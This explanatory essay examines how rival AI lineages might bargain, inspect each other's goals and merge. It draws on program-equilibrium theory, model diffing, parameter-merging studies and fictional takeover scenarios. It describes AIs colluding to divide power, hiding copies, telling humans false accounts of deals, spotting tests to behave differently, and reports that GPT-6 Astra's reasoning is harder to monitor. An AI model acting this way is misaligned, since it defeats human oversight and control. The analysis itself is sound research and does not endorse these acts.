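Even if one lineage honestly hands over all its parameters, another lineage may not be able to find the first lineage's goals in them. In an online discussion of Dai's merger proposal, a critic objected that an AI might act as if it had a utility function while the function was spread through a neural network in a form nobody could write down.

Dai replied that nobody would need to write the utility function down. Each AI could isolate the part of its network that encodes the function, and the merged AI could optimize a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. If that part can't be separated from the rest of the network, he expected there to be other AIs nearly as intelligent whose goals were separable. Those AIs would outcompete the ones without separable goals because they could merge and coordinate better.

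The first reply removes a real difficulty, since people already use neural networks to score things they can't define. But a score that works on familiar cases can fail on strange ones. Suppose the medical lineage's scoring part gives sensible plans up to 10, but a quirk makes it give 50 to a meaningless plan unlike anything in its training. The ecology lineage's part gives that plan 0. With equal weights, the plan gets (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × 0) = 25, so the merged AI prefers it to a plan that both parts score at 8. The medical lineage might never have found the meaningless plan alone, but a merged AI with both sides' machines would search more widely.

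A lineage could also deliberately exaggerate its scores. Dai explained in his reply how a merged AI might pursue two goals that nobody can write down, but he acknowledged that AIs would probably have to look inside each other's networks to settle the bargaining weights. The parties would therefore still need to understand those goals to agree on terms.

The second reply depends on how much merging is worth. In the earlier example where trade lost 10% of the ore in transit, merging raised the clip AI's output from 212 clips to 220, about 4%. That gain wouldn't justify separable goals if they made an AI 10% worse at everything else, though avoiding a ruinous war might. The reply also assumes that competition selects for AIs that can merge. At present, companies choose how to build AIs, and they have other priorities. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used looped Transformers, which run their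 data through the same layers repeatedly, in its GPT-6 Astra model. Several safety experts feared that other companies would follow and go further, and eventually produce models whose reasoning people couldn't read at all. This is only weak evidence against Dai, whose argument concerns competition among much more capable AIs over a longer period.

Dai has also suggested that self-improving AIs will probably end up with an explicit statement of their values, because this would protect them from drift and manipulation and help them coordinate. He thinks AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximizers, would have an advantage here, which he considers bad news. The medical lineage might easily isolate a target for the number of cures but find it much harder to isolate its concern for human welfare.

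### What a common ancestor reveals

A common ancestor can narrow the search. If the ecology lineage has a copy of the ancestor, it can compare that copy with the medical lineage to look for what changed after the two lineages separated, without having to understand the whole network. Researchers call this *model diffing*.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested a simple version. They fed the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text to a model before and after fine-tuning and recorded its *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They subtracted one set from the other at the first five positions in each text, then averaged the results. They translated this average difference into words, and also added an enlarged version of it back into the fine-tuned model to see what the model would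 write. A model they had trained on false facts about baking cakes produced words such as "culinary", even though the texts had nothing to do with baking.

They then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had been trained for. These were made from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts or bad advice, some were hiding a word in a guessing game, and one had picked up a love of cats from training on lists of numbers. For comparison, another agent could only chat with the models.

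| What the agent had | Broad purpose identified | Score of at least 4 out of 5 for detail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions and no activation results | 39% | 1% |

The ancestor doesn't have to be recent. For a smaller group of models, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before it had learned to chat, and the agent did about as well. So a lineage might be able to use an old copy of the ancestor even if both lineages have had a lot of other training since.

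But the method depends heavily on how narrow the training was. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged better than 2 out of 5 on the models with false facts. Even a tenth as much unrelated text weakened the traces considerably. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace, while more realistic training on a particular field left a partial one. A medical lineage that had learned from varied data over several generations might therefore be hard to read, even if nobody had tried to hide anything.

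Other researchers use *crosscoders*, which learn a common list of features for two models and show which features belong mostly to one of them. A feature might correspond to a subject or a habit of speech. Ordinary crosscoders can miss small changes, so *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the list for features that the two models don't share. It found features related to the new behaviour in all ten of the narrowly fine-tuned models it was tested on, while the best earlier crosscoder method tested succeeded on six. A feature counted only if adjusting it helped confirm that it affected the model's behaviour.

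Models may not need a common ancestor for this kind of comparison. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies model diffing to models from different developers, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. This takes more work, as each crosscoder learns from 100 million matched pairs of activations, whereas Minder and colleagues' averages used five positions in each of 10,000 texts. Related lineages might therefore be able to compare themselves with less work than unrelated ones.

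All these methods mostly show what a model was trained on, not what it would do with power. The ecology lineage already knows that its relative studied medicine. It wants to know how many wetlands the medical lineage would give up for a vaccine, and whether it would gamble on a war. The case of the cat-loving model comes closest to answering this kind of question, because the agent discovered a preference, not just a subject, but the agent didn't measure how much the model would trade for cats.

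Model diffing also raises the disclosure problem again. The medical lineage would have to hand over its parameters, and the ecology lineage could use them to run a private copy and practise negotiating against it. The comparison might therefore have to take place in a secure environment that releases only an agreed summary.

### Why watching and listening may not be enough

A lineage could test how the other behaves, for instance in a trial negotiation, instead of looking inside its network. This works only if the other lineage can't tell the trial from the real thing. DiGiovanni and Clifton faced the same problem with their simple programs. A program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and then cheat in reality, so their design hides from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it is. Hiding a test from a capable AI would be much harder, because it could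 notice an unrealistic detail, and being sure that it hadn't noticed would be harder still. Good behaviour in the trial would therefore be weak evidence about what it would do with half a data centre at stake.

Another approach is to read the other lineage's reasoning. Many current models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers monitor this *chain of thought* for signs of trouble. It could help a negotiating partner too, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Astra's model card, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the chain of thought.

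OpenAI says the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that it found no evidence of Astra hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Its other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. The result therefore doesn't show that Astra has bad goals, but it does make a clean chain of thought weaker evidence of good ones. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

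Activation comparisons are one such method, since they don't depend on what a model chooses to write. Very capable lineages might be much better at them than human researchers. But in Minder and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 was studying much weaker models that weren't trying to mislead it about their goals in a negotiation. If two lineages had similar abilities, each might know the other's methods and have a reason to defeat them. They might do better to build a new AI together in the open than to examine each other's networks, although they would still have to settle how strong each of them was.

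## What would make a merger binding?

A fair deal is worth little to the weaker side if the stronger side can break it. In the earlier example, country B would refuse to replace a war with the roll of a ten-sided die because country A, which has a 0.9 chance of winning the war, could lose the roll and attack anyway.

Compensating B doesn't solve the problem. B could surrender without a roll in return for something worth as much as its 10% chance, but A can take that back once it controls everything B had.

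Both deals fail because A would gain by breaking its promise when the time came to keep it. AIs may have remedies that countries lack. They could write the promise into the programs that decide what they do, and let each other read those programs. Or they could hand their machines to a joint successor, which would leave neither of them able to attack.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies players who each submit a computer program to act for them. Because a program is also a file, one program can read another before choosing an action.

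His main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each lineage can open its spare machines to the other (cooperate) or keep them closed (defect), with these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 2, B 2 | A 0, B 3 |
| **A defects** | A 3, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each.

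Now suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate. If A submits any other program, the texts differ, B's program defects, and A gets at most 1. Neither lineage can gain by switching programs, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*. A also can't wait for B to cooperate and then change its mind, because A's choice comes from the same program that B's program read.

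Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any outcome the players could reach, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. In this game, that minimum is 1 for each player. The programs could have A always cooperate and B cooperate only three times in four, which gives A 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and B (0.75 × 2) + (0.25 × 3) = 2.25. A would still lose by cheating. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that programs that ignore each other and play an ordinary equilibrium also form a program equilibrium. Readable programs make many deals enforceable, but the lineages would still have to bargain over which one.

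The proof assumes that a shared computer runs both programs, that both programs always finish, and that each player then does what its program selected. These are strong assumptions for two lineages on the brink of war. As with DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs, B would also need to verify that the program it reads is the one in control.

Comparing texts is also a very fragile test. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two programs that defect against each other even though they differ only in a comment, a note that has no effect on what a program does. Two lineages that have drifted apart would fail the test even if they differed in only one parameter. They could write a small program together and both submit it, but they would then need some way to make two huge neural networks follow it.

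### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a mathematical proof. Their program FairBot reads the other program's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with FairBot. Otherwise it defects.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. One might expect both searches to fail. In fact both succeed, for the following reason:

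1. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. A FairBot that finds such a proof cooperates.
3. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate.

Anyone can prove the third statement by reading the two programs. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then the statement is true" can also prove the statement itself. The system therefore proves that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot finds this proof and so cooperates.

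The theorem doesn't let anyone prove whatever they like, because for most statements a formal system can't prove that a proof would guarantee their truth. The theorem applies here because the code makes the prediction self-fulfilling. The logician Raymond Smullyan told a story about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it, and used the theorem to argue that the cure is therefore bound to work.

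Cheating fails because a sound proof system never proves anything false. If A submits a program that defects against FairBot, there is no proof that A's program cooperates, so FairBot defects too and A gets a payoff of 1. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) combines this with Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

FairBot suits lineages that have drifted apart, because two versions of it will cooperate even if their designers used different programming languages or, in many cases, different proof systems. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and get a payoff of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects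 against a program that always cooperates.

They defend this with the example of someone who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate into something much worse but doesn't, so in a sense it is cooperating. Nobody thinks they should return the favour by going out and spreading it. The example is less comforting if the generous party is another lineage. If developers trained the ecology lineage to help anyone who asks, a medical lineage that reasoned like PrudentBot would have no reason to give anything back.

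No program is best against every opponent, because for any program a lineage submits, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Two lineages would therefore have to agree on what sort of program to use before this approach could help them.

### Where the proofs run into trouble

The proofs about FairBot place no limit on how long it can search. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that look only for proofs up to a fixed length. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with such a limit. CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", cooperates by default.

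Two CUPODs with a large enough limit defect against each other, while two such DUPOCs cooperate, even though CUPOD looks like the friendlier program. Löb's theorem explains both results. A proof that two CUPODs will defect would make them defect, so the prediction is self-fulfilling, like the FairBots' prediction of cooperation. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty members what two DUPOCs would do, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and both programs would defect.

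This is a serious problem for program equilibrium, which assumes that designers choose their programs well. Critch and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to treat designers as in equilibrium when they can't foresee the result of a single game. DUPOC is only a few lines long, yet nearly everyone was wrong about how it would play. The paper also lists ten open problems, including what happens when DUPOC plays against CUPOD.

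The limit on proof length also matters. A CUPOD that considers only proofs of up to ten characters will cooperate with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. Finding a long proof by searching every possible text in alphabetical order would take hopelessly long, but lineages could avoid much of the search by giving each other the proof to check. Critch and colleagues expect two DUPOCs could run this way on an ordinary computer, though they leave it as an open problem.

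It is harder to see how the method would apply to neural networks. DUPOC cooperates only if it can verify that the other program will cooperate, so it defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to analyse. A network with billions of parameters is an extreme case. Critch and colleagues also describe a probabilistic version, which cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with probability at least q. If q is 0.95, two such programs both cooperate at least (2 × 0.95) − 1 = 90% of the time. But this version still requires a proof about what a network will do, which a record of good behaviour in tests doesn't provide.

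An early attempt to apply these ideas was discouraging. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored the code. The organizers of a later tournament instead gave entrants a safe way to simulate their opponents.

The simulation method in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), which DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted, also avoids proofs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such programs respond the same way to any two opponents that act the same, even if their code is very different. Researchers have also begun to test language models in such games, for example in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

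Even with perfect proofs, a program binds a lineage only for as long as the lineage can't replace it. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that inspect each other and sign an affidavit predicting that both will cooperate. The affidavit adds no means of enforcement, so it works only if each institution already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. Tennenholtz's players each submit a program once, but a lineage that can retrain itself could show the other lineage an honest program today and run a different one after losing the roll.

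### Building and empowering a joint successor

A joint successor avoids the problem of later changes if its parents give up the power to make them. Dai's proposal leaves most practical details open, but the lineages would need to complete at least three stages.

The two lineages would start by designing a successor together. They would have to agree on its goal and on everything that could affect it, including the training data and the tests. Each would have to check the other's contributions, because a few carefully chosen examples might give the successor a secret preference for one lineage.

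The lineages would then watch each other build the merged AI, which Dai thought much easier than checking an existing one. If the training is exactly repeatable, each lineage could run it on its own machines and check that it produces the same parameters.

Finally, the lineages would transfer their machines and everything else they control to the successor. Until they do, either lineage could switch the successor off, but afterwards neither can do much about a result it dislikes. This is the most dangerous stage, because each lineage has to give up some of its strength before it can be sure that the other will do the same.

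The best-known description of such a handover is in AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario about superhuman AI published in April 2025. It has two endings, and in both of them American and Chinese AIs design a successor called Consensus-1. In one ending, Consensus-1 takes on the values of both parents, which makes it a goal merger. In the other, each parent keeps its own goals, and the overriding purpose of Consensus-1 is to enforce a treaty that divides the resources of space between them. In both endings, at least some of the people involved get a false account of the deal.

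The AIs in the treaty version don't trust each other at all. They design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and each country replaces its old chips in steps, so that both finish at about the same time. The most important chips can go first, so that backing out would hurt a side even early on. According to an appendix on coordination, neither side would want to back out, because a side that broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran the new AI, as well as all of its opponent's.

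Suppose the two sides start with 100 units of computing power each, and the new AI always sides against whoever breaks the deal:

| Share replaced on each side | What the defector still controls | What it has to fight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 110 |
| 30% | 70 | 130 |
| 50% | 50 | 150 |

The same arithmetic shows when A and B could safely roll their die. Suppose A has 90 units and B has 10, each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. Before the roll, A expects 0.9 of the prize from the deal and always less from a war, so it has no reason to stop handing over machines. If A loses the roll, it gets nothing from the deal and will attack if it expects any net gain from a war.

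- With 30% of the machines replaced, A still controls 63 units, so a war is worth 0.63 − 0.1 = 0.53.
- With 89% replaced, it controls about 10 units, so a war is worth about 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

They should therefore wait to roll the die until the handover is nearly finished. They would also need a successor that accepts any result of the roll. As Dai's paperclip and staple example showed, a successor that simply maximizes a weighted sum might find a reason to skip the roll.

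### From mutual dependence to a treaty

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a different version of the story, in which two AIs cooperate for a while without any successor. Chinese developers make one of them, Deep-1, by fine-tuning a stolen copy of an American model, Agent-2. The other, Agent-4, is a later model from the company that built Agent-2. The two AIs are therefore much closer to diverged lineages than to AIs from different galaxies.

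When hackers bring a copy of Agent-4 to China, it and the Chinese company's AI form what the scenario compares to a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both work together throughout the company's research, but they don't merge their goals. For each AI, the best policy would be to cooperate while that is useful and betray the other as soon as it could take power alone. The arrangement holds because neither AI ever becomes able to do so.

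Mutual dependence suits lineages that share a data centre, because they don't need to inspect each other's goals or build anything, and they may depend on each other already. But the arrangement lasts only as long as the balance of power does. If the medical lineage learned to run the ecology lineage's half of the cooling system, it would lose its main reason to behave well.

Later in the scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2, the successor to Deep-1, make a deal with a third AI, Elara-3, which represents the United States. They can't rely on mutual dependence this time, because Elara-3 may soon become capable enough to defeat them both. The three agree that Deep-2 will get half of space and the others a quarter each, and they design a Consensus-1 to enforce the deal.

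The process is much harder than in the earlier scenario. Making enough of the special chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, the parties shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, and station inspectors at the data centres. They hope undeclared machines make up less than 5% of the total. The deal holds, though the AIs are never entirely sure that they have built it into Consensus-1's goals.

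Both scenarios are imagined, so neither is evidence that such a handover would work. The second also doesn't independently confirm the first, because its main author took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after trying two other endings, one of them without a Consensus-1, and running into problems with both. He isn't sure whether those problems reflect a lack of imagination or something real about the situation. He also says the deal could plausibly have collapsed, and that he wrote the version where it holds largely because it was easier to model.

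The scenarios are still useful because they are specific enough to test. For example, shutting down 90% of a data centre for three months would deprive the medical and ecology lineages of about 22% of a year's computing. In the earlier example where trade lost some ore in transit, merging raised the clip AI's output by about 4%. At that rate, the lineages would need about six years to make up for the shutdown.

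### Hidden copies and shifts of power

A lineage can hand over its parameters and still keep a copy, unlike a general who surrenders his tanks. The copy could sit on a disk for years, using no power, until somebody starts it. A lineage with no plan to cheat might still keep one in case the other side does. If the other side found the copy, it would have no easy way to tell whether the copy was a precaution or part of a plan to cheat.

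*AI 2027* answers this by saying that the parties don't need to find every hidden data centre before the handover. Once most of a country's machines run the new AI, those machines are bound to hunt for the rest, so cheating in secret becomes very risky. Both scenarios also concentrate on controlling chips, which makes sense because a copy can't do anything without a machine to run on. If A hides 5 of its 100 units and the new AI ends up with the other 195, A has little hope of winning a war.

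That answer is fairly convincing if the outcome of a conflict depends on computing power, but weaker if a small force can do great damage. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States has to carry out mass surveillance to make sure that Agent-4 isn't adding to a stock of biological weapons, which counting chips wouldn't reveal. A hidden copy might also only need to make a threat that the joint successor took seriously, rather than win a war.

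The balance of power can also shift during the handover, even if nobody hides anything. In the table, the new AI starts work as soon as a machine changes hands. In practice, replacing chips takes time, and a machine can't defend anyone while it is out of service. Suppose A and B have 100 units each and have agreed to share everything equally. Each side would again lose a tenth of the prize in a war.

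- If A has 30 units out of service and B has none, B's chance of winning a war is 100/170, or 59%. After the damage, a war is worth 0.49 to B, so it keeps to the deal.
- If A has 40 units out of service, B's chance is 100/160, or 62.5%. A war is now worth 0.525, so B attacks.

The parties can hold each other to the agreement by replacing machines in small batches. The less a war would destroy, the smaller the batches need to be. This method doesn't protect against a sudden discovery that makes one side much stronger, so the AI Futures Project's scenario includes a ban on AI research until the new chips are in place, though that ban is also an agreement that somebody has to enforce.

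### When nobody else can enforce the deal

People usually solve these problems with help from outside. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes institutions that make cooperation possible by linking one interaction to many others, changing the rewards, or making a conditional promise binding. For example, two companies can rely on a contract because a court will enforce it.

If two AIs hold all the power between them, they have no court to enforce a merger. They can still punish each other while they expect to keep dealing with each other, but a merger ends those dealings. The last batch of machines is a particular problem, because A has nothing left to withhold if B doesn't hand it over. By then, however, the joint successor should be strong enough to act as the court. The AI Futures Project similarly compares the AIs to people who submit to a government so that their neighbours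 can't rob them. But people usually live under a government that already exists, whereas the AIs would have to create theirs while they could still rob each other.

More parties would mean more possible enforcers, but the parties could also form alliances. Barasz and colleagues find it easier to imagine two programs agreeing to cooperate than three agreeing on how to divide a prize by majority vote. If programs A and B agree to take half each, the third program, C, can offer A 60% to change sides. B can then offer A 70%, or offer C half, and any other division can be undone in the same way.

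The medical and ecology lineages aren't in this position, because someone else owns their machines. The developer could enforce a merger, as a court would, by keeping a trusted log of the handover or refusing to run hidden copies. But an owner that can enforce a merger can also forbid it or change its terms.

### Can anyone build an AI with a chosen goal?

All of this assumes that the parties know how to give the successor the goal they agreed on. *AI 2027* acknowledges that this is impossible today, but argues that it will be easy once researchers can generally give superhuman AIs the goals their makers intend, since an AI that can reliably follow a specification can also reliably follow a treaty.

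The argument is reasonable, but it covers only part of what a merger needs. A company that builds an AI for itself only has to convince itself that the AI has the right goal, whereas two rival lineages have to convince each other. The lineage that is better at engineering might be able to hide a flaw that the other can't find.

They wouldn't need complete certainty. In the earlier dispute over a pool of computing time, A expected 0.5 of the pool from a war and B expected 0.3, while a deal gave them 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose they carry out the deal by building a successor, and both get nothing if it has the wrong goal. A should agree only if the chance that it has the right goal is above 0.5/0.6, or 83%, and B only if that chance is above 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If they could enforce a division of the pool another way, the successor would have to be much more reliable than that, or able to do much more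 with the pool than they could.

*AI 2027* also mentions a possible shortcut for an AI designing its own successor, which is to try designs that contain copies of itself. Such designs would be too inefficient for human designers. The shortcut is less useful in a merger, because B has no reason to trust a successor built around a copy of A. Lineages with a common ancestor could perhaps use a copy of the ancestor instead, since both know it and neither has influenced it since they separated. But the successor might inherit the ancestor's faults, and because both lineages descend from that ancestor, they could easily overlook the same ones.

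## What can present AI systems do that resembles merging or bargaining?

Engineers can already merge two AI models by averaging their parameters, without any further training. If θ_A and θ_B are the parameters of the medical and ecology lineages' networks, the merged network has the parameters

λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B

where λ is the medical network's share of the mix. At λ = 0.5, a parameter that is 0.2 in one network and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4.

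Averaging two networks' parameters usually fails if the networks had different random starting points. For example, one tiny network might have two internal units, the first responding to medical words and the second to words about habitats, while another has the same units in the opposite order. The two networks behave identically, but each unit in their average responds equally to both subjects, so the merged network can't distinguish medicine from habitats.

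Networks fine-tuned from one base avoid this problem because they inherit the same arrangement. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) also points out that pretraining keeps such networks from moving far apart, and that when two networks are close, the ones in between tend to work too. Engineers have tried rearranging the units of unrelated networks until they match, but the paper describes the results up to 2023 as moderate. Parameter merging is therefore much more promising for two lineages with a common ancestor than for Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack AIs.

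The method became popular after Wortsman and colleagues published *Model soups* in 2022. They averaged several fine-tuned versions of one model, and Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, credit them with showing that the average can perform better on new data than any single version. But those versions had all learned similar things. The more relevant question for a goal merger is what happens when the networks have learned different goals.

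### Averaging networks with different rewards

Rame and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to raise a score called the reward. They trained two copies of a language model, LLaMA-7B, to summarize news articles. One copy was rewarded for completeness and the other for factual accuracy, each scored by a separate judge model. They then averaged the two copies in many proportions and scored the results with both judge models.

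They compared this with a more compute-intensive method that trains a separate network for each mix of the two rewards. Each network learns to maximize a weighted sum, much as Dai's joint successor would. Rame and colleagues measured how far each method's whole range of compromises fell short of an ideal point, so a lower number is better.

| Task | Averaged parameters | Training on the weighted sum |
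|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Averaging needed only two training runs, and it did slightly worse on news and slightly better on Reddit posts. In an experiment with image generators, mixing in 10% or 20% of a second network even improved the first network's score from its own judge.

The method assumes that, for each reward, the merged network scores at least as well as the weighted average of its parents' scores. If the medical network scores 10 on medicine and 2 on ecology, and the ecology network does the reverse, an even mix should score at least 6 on both. Tossing a coin to decide which network to keep would also give each lineage 6 on average, so the assumption implies that averaging the networks is at least as good for both lineages as a lottery.

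Rame and colleagues proved that this approximately holds in a simplified case, and otherwise they rely on experiments. They also measured how the judges scored the networks' outputs. A network that scores high for factual accuracy may not aim for accuracy in situations unlike its training, so these results are weaker evidence about merging goals than about merging skills.

### When the average is worse than a coin toss

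Later work shows that the assumption can fail badly. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested 22 merges of specialists that came from common base models. Fifteen did about as well as the base model or better, but the other seven did much worse.

The merge that one study examined most closely combined a mathematics specialist, which averaged 61.5 on six tests, with a coding specialist, which averaged 64.8. Choosing between the two at random would give an average of about 63, but the plain merge averaged 49.5. On one of the tests, a set of school mathematics problems, both specialists scored above 80 and the merged model scored 22.

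Lee and colleagues trace the damage to *interference*, which they measure by how much the specialists disagree about how to change each parameter. The measure is the average of the squared changes minus the square of the average change. For two specialists, it works like this:

| Change by A | Change by B | Average change | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| +4 | 0 | +2 | 4 |
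| +3 | −3 | 0 | 9 |

In the middle row, only A changed the parameter, so averaging keeps half of A's change. In the last row, both specialists learned something, and averaging erases it.

Lee and colleagues calculate a warning score before merging, based on the interference and the strength of the merge. A threshold on this score caught five of the seven bad merges and raised no false alarms. The score then correctly predicted the outcomes of 12 of 14 more merges. But researchers disagree about exactly what to look for. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes opposing changes, like those in the last row, as perhaps the most harmful kind of conflict. Lee and colleagues found that merges with more of these conflicts tended to fail less often.

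In one of their experiments, they trained one copy of a model on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts, and tracked the warning score during training. With training steps of a fixed size, the score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of text, so four times as much separate training doubled it. When they continued with larger steps, each copy became better at its own subject, but the score crossed the threshold and, as it had predicted, a plain average of the two copies failed. Two lineages could therefore lose the option of averaging simply by becoming good at their separate jobs, which is another reason to merge early if they merge at all.

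Lee and colleagues also offer a repair that averages the changes and then discards those that are small compared with the interference. It prevented a collapse in the mathematics and coding merge, raising its score on the six tests from 49.5 to 67.8. But a merged model can still lose much of the ability that made a parent worth merging. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the repaired model scored 30.2, while the mathematics specialist had scored 53.6.

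Merging models that weren't designed to fit together usually achieves little, even when the merged model doesn't collapse. Hitit and colleagues collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models and merged them in randomly chosen groups. Of the six methods they tried, only the simplest reliably beat the base model, and the gain was generally below 1%.

An equal mix may not give both lineages equal influence, either. The survey notes that a model whose training changed its parameters more can dominate the merged result. If A changed a parameter by +1 and B changed it by −5, the average is −2, which is in B's direction. Lee and colleagues address this by shrinking each specialist's changes to the same overall size. Two lineages would have to agree on a correction like this, for much the same reason they need a common scale for their utilities. Without such a correction, either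 could gain influence over the merged network by making larger changes to its own parameters beforehand, just as it could gain votes by starting extra copies of itself.

### Does safety training survive?

Developers train most chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and a merge can weaken this training. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes averaging a model trained for safety with one trained for usefulness. The plain average often combined the faults of both, giving technical hints in reply to harmful requests but refusing harmless ones, such as basic questions about sorting medical patients by urgency. The paper's own method stays closer to the safety model on dangerous questions and to the useful model on ordinary ones.

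*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed each of two chat models with the base model it came from, in proportions from 10% to 90%. Scores on a test of toxic language got worse as the base model's share rose, then levelled off at about the base model's score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. That makes sense if the safety training had mostly taught the models when to hold back and removed little of what they knew.

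*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) reports that when one copy of a small model learned to recognize harmful requests and another learned to refuse them, merging the two caused refusal to overwrite recognition, even though the skills seem complementary. Merging can also help with safety. *SafeMERGE* (2025) takes a model that has lost some of its safety training through later fine-tuning and merges only the damaged layers with those of a safe model. This restores much of the lost safety with little loss of usefulness.

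These studies used different models and methods, so they don't support a general rule about which safety training survives. But they suggest that tests of the two parents are weak evidence of how the merged model will behave. Even if the medical and ecology lineages had both passed their developer's safety tests, the developer would still need to test their average from scratch.

### What the networks don't do

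In all these experiments, people choose the networks, the proportions and the method. The networks don't bargain, and neither can refuse a result that serves it badly, so this kind of merge has no disagreement point. It is closer to what an owner might do with two lineages than to what the lineages might agree on.

But lineages that did reach an agreement might find parameter merging useful for carrying it out, because it is difficult to check that a joint successor has had the agreed training, and averaging is much easier to verify. If both lineages have both sets of parameters, each can compute the average on its own machines and confirm that it matches the successor. They would still have to reveal their parameters to each other, which is risky, and one of them could have altered its network before handing it over. Even a matching average wouldn't show that the successor pursues the right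 goal.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Related models can also influence each other without a merge. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

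1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it is now more likely to name cats.

The effect seemed to depend on the models being related. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Cloud and colleagues' work, a love of owls passed between models with the same base but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation was that if the teacher and student start with the same parameters, then under certain conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its parameters towards the teacher's. The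 student becomes more like the teacher in general, including in traits that don't appear in the lists of numbers.

In most of the more recent experiments, closely related models influenced each other more than unrelated ones did, but the results conflict on whether unrelated models can influence each other at all. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that attempts to pass on a love of cats, dogs and tigers between OLMo and Qwen models failed in both directions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a weak effect between unrelated models. After training on a million lists from a cat-loving Qwen model, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few per cent.

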